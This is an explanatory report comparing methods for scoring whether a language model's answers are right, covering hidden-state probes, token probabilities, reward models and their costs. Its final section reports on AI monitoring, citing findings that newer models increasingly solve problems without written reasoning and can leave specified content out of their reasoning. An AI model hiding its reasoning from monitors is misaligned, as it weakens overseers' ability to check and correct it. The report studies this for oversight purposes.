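| Outcome reward model | Marked answers, often from thousands of gold answers | A whole language model | About 1 second for 8 billion parameters | Text | Test again; retrain for unfamiliar questions |
| Process reward model | Human step labels, or estimates from continuations | A whole language model | One pass, as above | Text with written steps | Test again; collect new step labels for a new task |

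### Running time

Wang and colleagues timed CoE with Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. The model took 12.59 seconds on average to write an answer, and computing the score took 1.12 milliseconds. The scoring time appears to cover only the arithmetic, after the software has collected the hidden states. Llama-3-8B produces 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers for every token, so storing them all for a 12,000-token answer would take about 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes per number. But CoE uses only the average at each layer, so the software can keep running totals, about 135,000 numbers in all, and discard each token's vectors after adding them.

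Miao and colleagues timed Circe on the same model and dataset. Generating an answer took 3.69 seconds, and Circe added 0.67 seconds, or 18 per cent, including its work during generation. The two papers' generation times are so far apart that their hardware, software or answer lengths must have differed, so the 600-fold difference between the times added by Circe and CoE is not a reliable measure of their relative speed.

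The papers disagree even more about how long token probabilities take to compute. Wang and colleagues report 10.32 seconds for the softmax calculation, almost as long as generating the answer, while Miao and colleagues report 0.07 seconds. The lower figure is more believable because a model normally computes these probabilities anyway when it samples each token. So CoE has no real speed advantage over token probabilities.

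Judging a single answer avoids the time needed to sample more. EigenScore uses ten answers, so at 3.69 seconds each, the nine extra ones would take 33 seconds. A vote over 40 solutions needs 39 extra ones, which would take 144 seconds. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but still uses more computation.

Verifiers that read text are slower than probes, but they add little to the time taken to generate an answer. When Ghasemabadi and Niu raised the limit on answer length from 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model's time rose from 930 to 2,465 milliseconds, while Gnosis stayed at 25. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs two minutes for 12,000 tokens, so the reward model's 930 milliseconds add less than 1 per cent. Memory is the bigger burden, since 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. A verifier that writes out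 its reasoning is much slower. ThinkPRM writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per check, which would take 10 to 50 seconds at 100 tokens a second.

Ghasemabadi and Niu paid $25 for about 24 hours of processor time, so these times can be priced roughly at a dollar an hour. At that rate, scoring the company's 1,000 answers with Circe would cost about 20 cents, and generating nine extra answers to each question would cost about $9. For a million answers a day, scoring would cost about $190 a day and generating the extra answers about $9,200. Processing many answers at once would reduce both figures, but generating extra answers would still be far more expensive.

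### The price of labels

The cost of human labels depends mostly on how long a person takes to read each solution. If a reader earns $30 an hour and takes five minutes per solution, each solution costs $2.50. At that rate, the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K would take 6,250 hours and cost about $190,000, not counting recruitment, training and quality checks. The 1,000 solutions used for ThinkPRM would cost $2,500. Readers who can judge competition mathematics may well charge more than $30 an hour, and unclear customer answers would each need several readers.

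Estimating step labels from continuations replaces human labelling with computation. Math-Shepherd needed roughly 21 million continuations. At 3.69 seconds each, they would take about 21,500 hours of processor time and cost about $21,500. This estimate is probably too high, because continuations are shorter than full answers and a processor can generate many at once. Paying people to read the same 440,000 solutions would cost $1.1 million. However, continuations require gold answers, so they save money only for a user who already has those answers.

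Marking whole answers is cheaper. If a gold answer exists and a person needs 30 seconds to compare it with the model's sentence or two, 200 marks cost $50. Without a gold answer, the person has to work out what is right, and at five minutes per answer, 200 marks cost $500. These are small sums for a company that relies on the answers, so going without labels is often a choice.

### The price of access

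Commercial interfaces usually return text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not hidden states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CoE therefore can't score answers from closed models such as GPT-4. Ye and Durrett's calibrator can score them if the interface returns token probabilities.

A company could switch to an open model to get access to hidden states, but a weaker model may lose more accuracy than the score recovers. Suppose a closed model gets 800 of the 1,000 questions right and an open model gets 700. If the company uses a hidden-state score with an AUROC of 0.70 to hold back 300 of the open model's answers, about 78 per cent of the answers it sends will be right. Without a score, the closed model would answer every customer and be right 80 per cent of the time.

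Access to a model's internals also takes engineering work. Gnosis and HeadEntropy read attention weights, and Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads. For a 12,000-token text, those heads would produce 147 billion weights. Storing them at two bytes each would take nearly 300 gigabytes, unless the software shrinks each head's grid of weights as soon as it computes it.

The 78 per cent figure comes from a simple model in which the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread. The table applies that model to a company that has 1,000 answers, 700 of them right, and sends the 700 with the highest scores.

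| AUROC | Wrong answers sent | Accuracy of the answers sent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 210 | 70 |
| 0.60 | 183 | 74 |
| 0.70 | 154 | 78 |
| 0.75 | 138 | 80 |
| 0.80 | 121 | 83 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 88 |

### An open model and no answer key

Among scores computed from the answering model itself, the evidence favours average token probability as the first choice. CoE did better in the original tests, but Ghasemabadi and Niu tested four newer models on trivia and academic questions, and token probability beat both versions of CoE in all eight combinations, by 0.01 to 0.19 in AUROC. On the academic questions, the AUROCs were roughly 0.70 for token probability and 0.60 for CoE. At those values, the company would send about 154 wrong answers using token probability and 183 using CoE.

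Circe may be better than either token probability or CoE-C. On Qwen2.5-14B, the newest of the five models in the main tests, its AUROC on knowledge questions was 0.72, compared with 0.68 for token probability and 0.66 for CoE-C. But all five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the company would have to use the weights that Miao and colleagues chose. If the questions have fixed options, the probability of the chosen option after the reasoning is probably better, given STEP's results.

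The company could also pay for a strong model to judge each answer, which requires no labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat token probability on trivia answers from three of the four models, with AUROCs of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.75 against 0.63, 0.67 and 0.71. On answers from gpt-oss-20b, the largest of the four, Gemini scored 0.74 and token probability scored 0.79. Newer judges should do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

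The company should have low confidence in any of these choices, because it can't tell whether the score works on its own questions. An expert could mark 67 answers in under six hours, for about $170 at the assumed rate. That would usually be enough to show whether the score tends to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

### An open model and 200 marked answers

With 200 marked answers, the company can compare several scores that need no training and keep the one that works best. The better score can depend on the model. Miao and colleagues tested an "energy" score, computed from the raw vocabulary scores that softmax turns into probabilities. On mathematics answers from Qwen2.5-14B, its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.62 for token probability. On answers from Llama-3-8B, it was 0.53, compared with 0.58. Choosing between the two scores required labels, but a test on 200 answers would usually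 reveal a gap as large as the one on Qwen.

The labels can also train a small probe. The simplest kind suits so few examples. It is the direction from the average hidden state of the wrong answers to the average hidden state of the right ones. The company should divide its 200 answers into five groups of 40, find the direction from four groups, score the fifth, and repeat until every answer has a score from a probe that was not trained on it. It can then fit two weights to combine the probe's score with token probability, rotating through the groups in the same way.

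The evidence weakly favours this combination. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got good results from 160 questions, but their probe predicted success before the model answered. LiLaVe, SWIFT and Gnosis, which judge finished answers, all learned from thousands of examples or more. If the probe raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.75, the company would send 16 fewer wrong answers. But with 140 right and 60 wrong answers, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.75 is about 0.035, so the test might not detect the improvement. If the combination doesn't clearly beat token probability, the company should keep the simpler score.

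The 200 answers are more useful for setting a threshold. If the company would send the top 140 and 80 per cent of those are right, it can be fairly sure that between 73 and 87 per cent of the answers it sends will be right, provided that new questions resemble the marked ones.

### A closed model and a large answer key

Suppose the company uses a closed model and has 10,000 older questions with known correct answers. It can collect one answer from the model to each question, have a program or another model mark the answers, and have a person check a sample of the marks. It might train a verifier on 7,000 of the marked answers and keep 3,000 for testing.

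The evidence favours having an open model read each answer and training a probe on that model's hidden states. When LiLaVe did this with another model's answers, its AUROC fell by at most 0.02. SWIFT matched or beat a much larger text-reading reward model retrained on similar data, though it had access to the solving model's own hidden states. Reading an answer should take about as long as running a reward model of the same size, so the saving is mainly in training.

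Ghasemabadi and Niu warn that Gnosis doesn't transfer well between unrelated models, or between models that write long reasoning and models that don't. This matters less here, because the company would train its probe on the closed model's own answers. But if the provider replaces the model, the style of the answers could change, and the company would have to mark a few hundred new answers to check the probe.

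A verifier trained on thousands of similar questions will probably beat an untrained score. It is less clear whether a probe will beat a trained text-reading verifier or a strong model prompted to judge, but comparing them on the test set can settle this. The test set has 2,100 right and 900 wrong answers, so the standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 is about 0.008. A difference too small to detect would hardly matter, since going from 0.80 to 0.82 would prevent only about seven wrong answers in the batch of 1,000.

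None of these cases requires human step labels. Such labels are worth paying for when the company needs to know where a solution went wrong, or when a correct answer reached by bad reasoning would do harm.

### Use in deployed systems

The best-documented uses of these signals in late 2026 are in monitoring AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The monitors look for misbehaviour rather than wrong answers, but developers face the same choice between reading text and reading activations. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that developers typically have one model review another's actions and written reasoning.

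That text is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

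Anthropic has seen the same trend in its own models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words, which makes tools that inspect activations more urgent. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

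Scoring methods differ in how much they depend on the model writing out its reasoning. If the model writes only an answer, a process reward model has no steps to score, and Ye and Durrett's calibrator has no explanation to compare with the source. An outcome reward model can still score the answer, but with less information. A probe can still use the hidden states, but one trained on answers with written reasoning would need to be tested again on answers without it.
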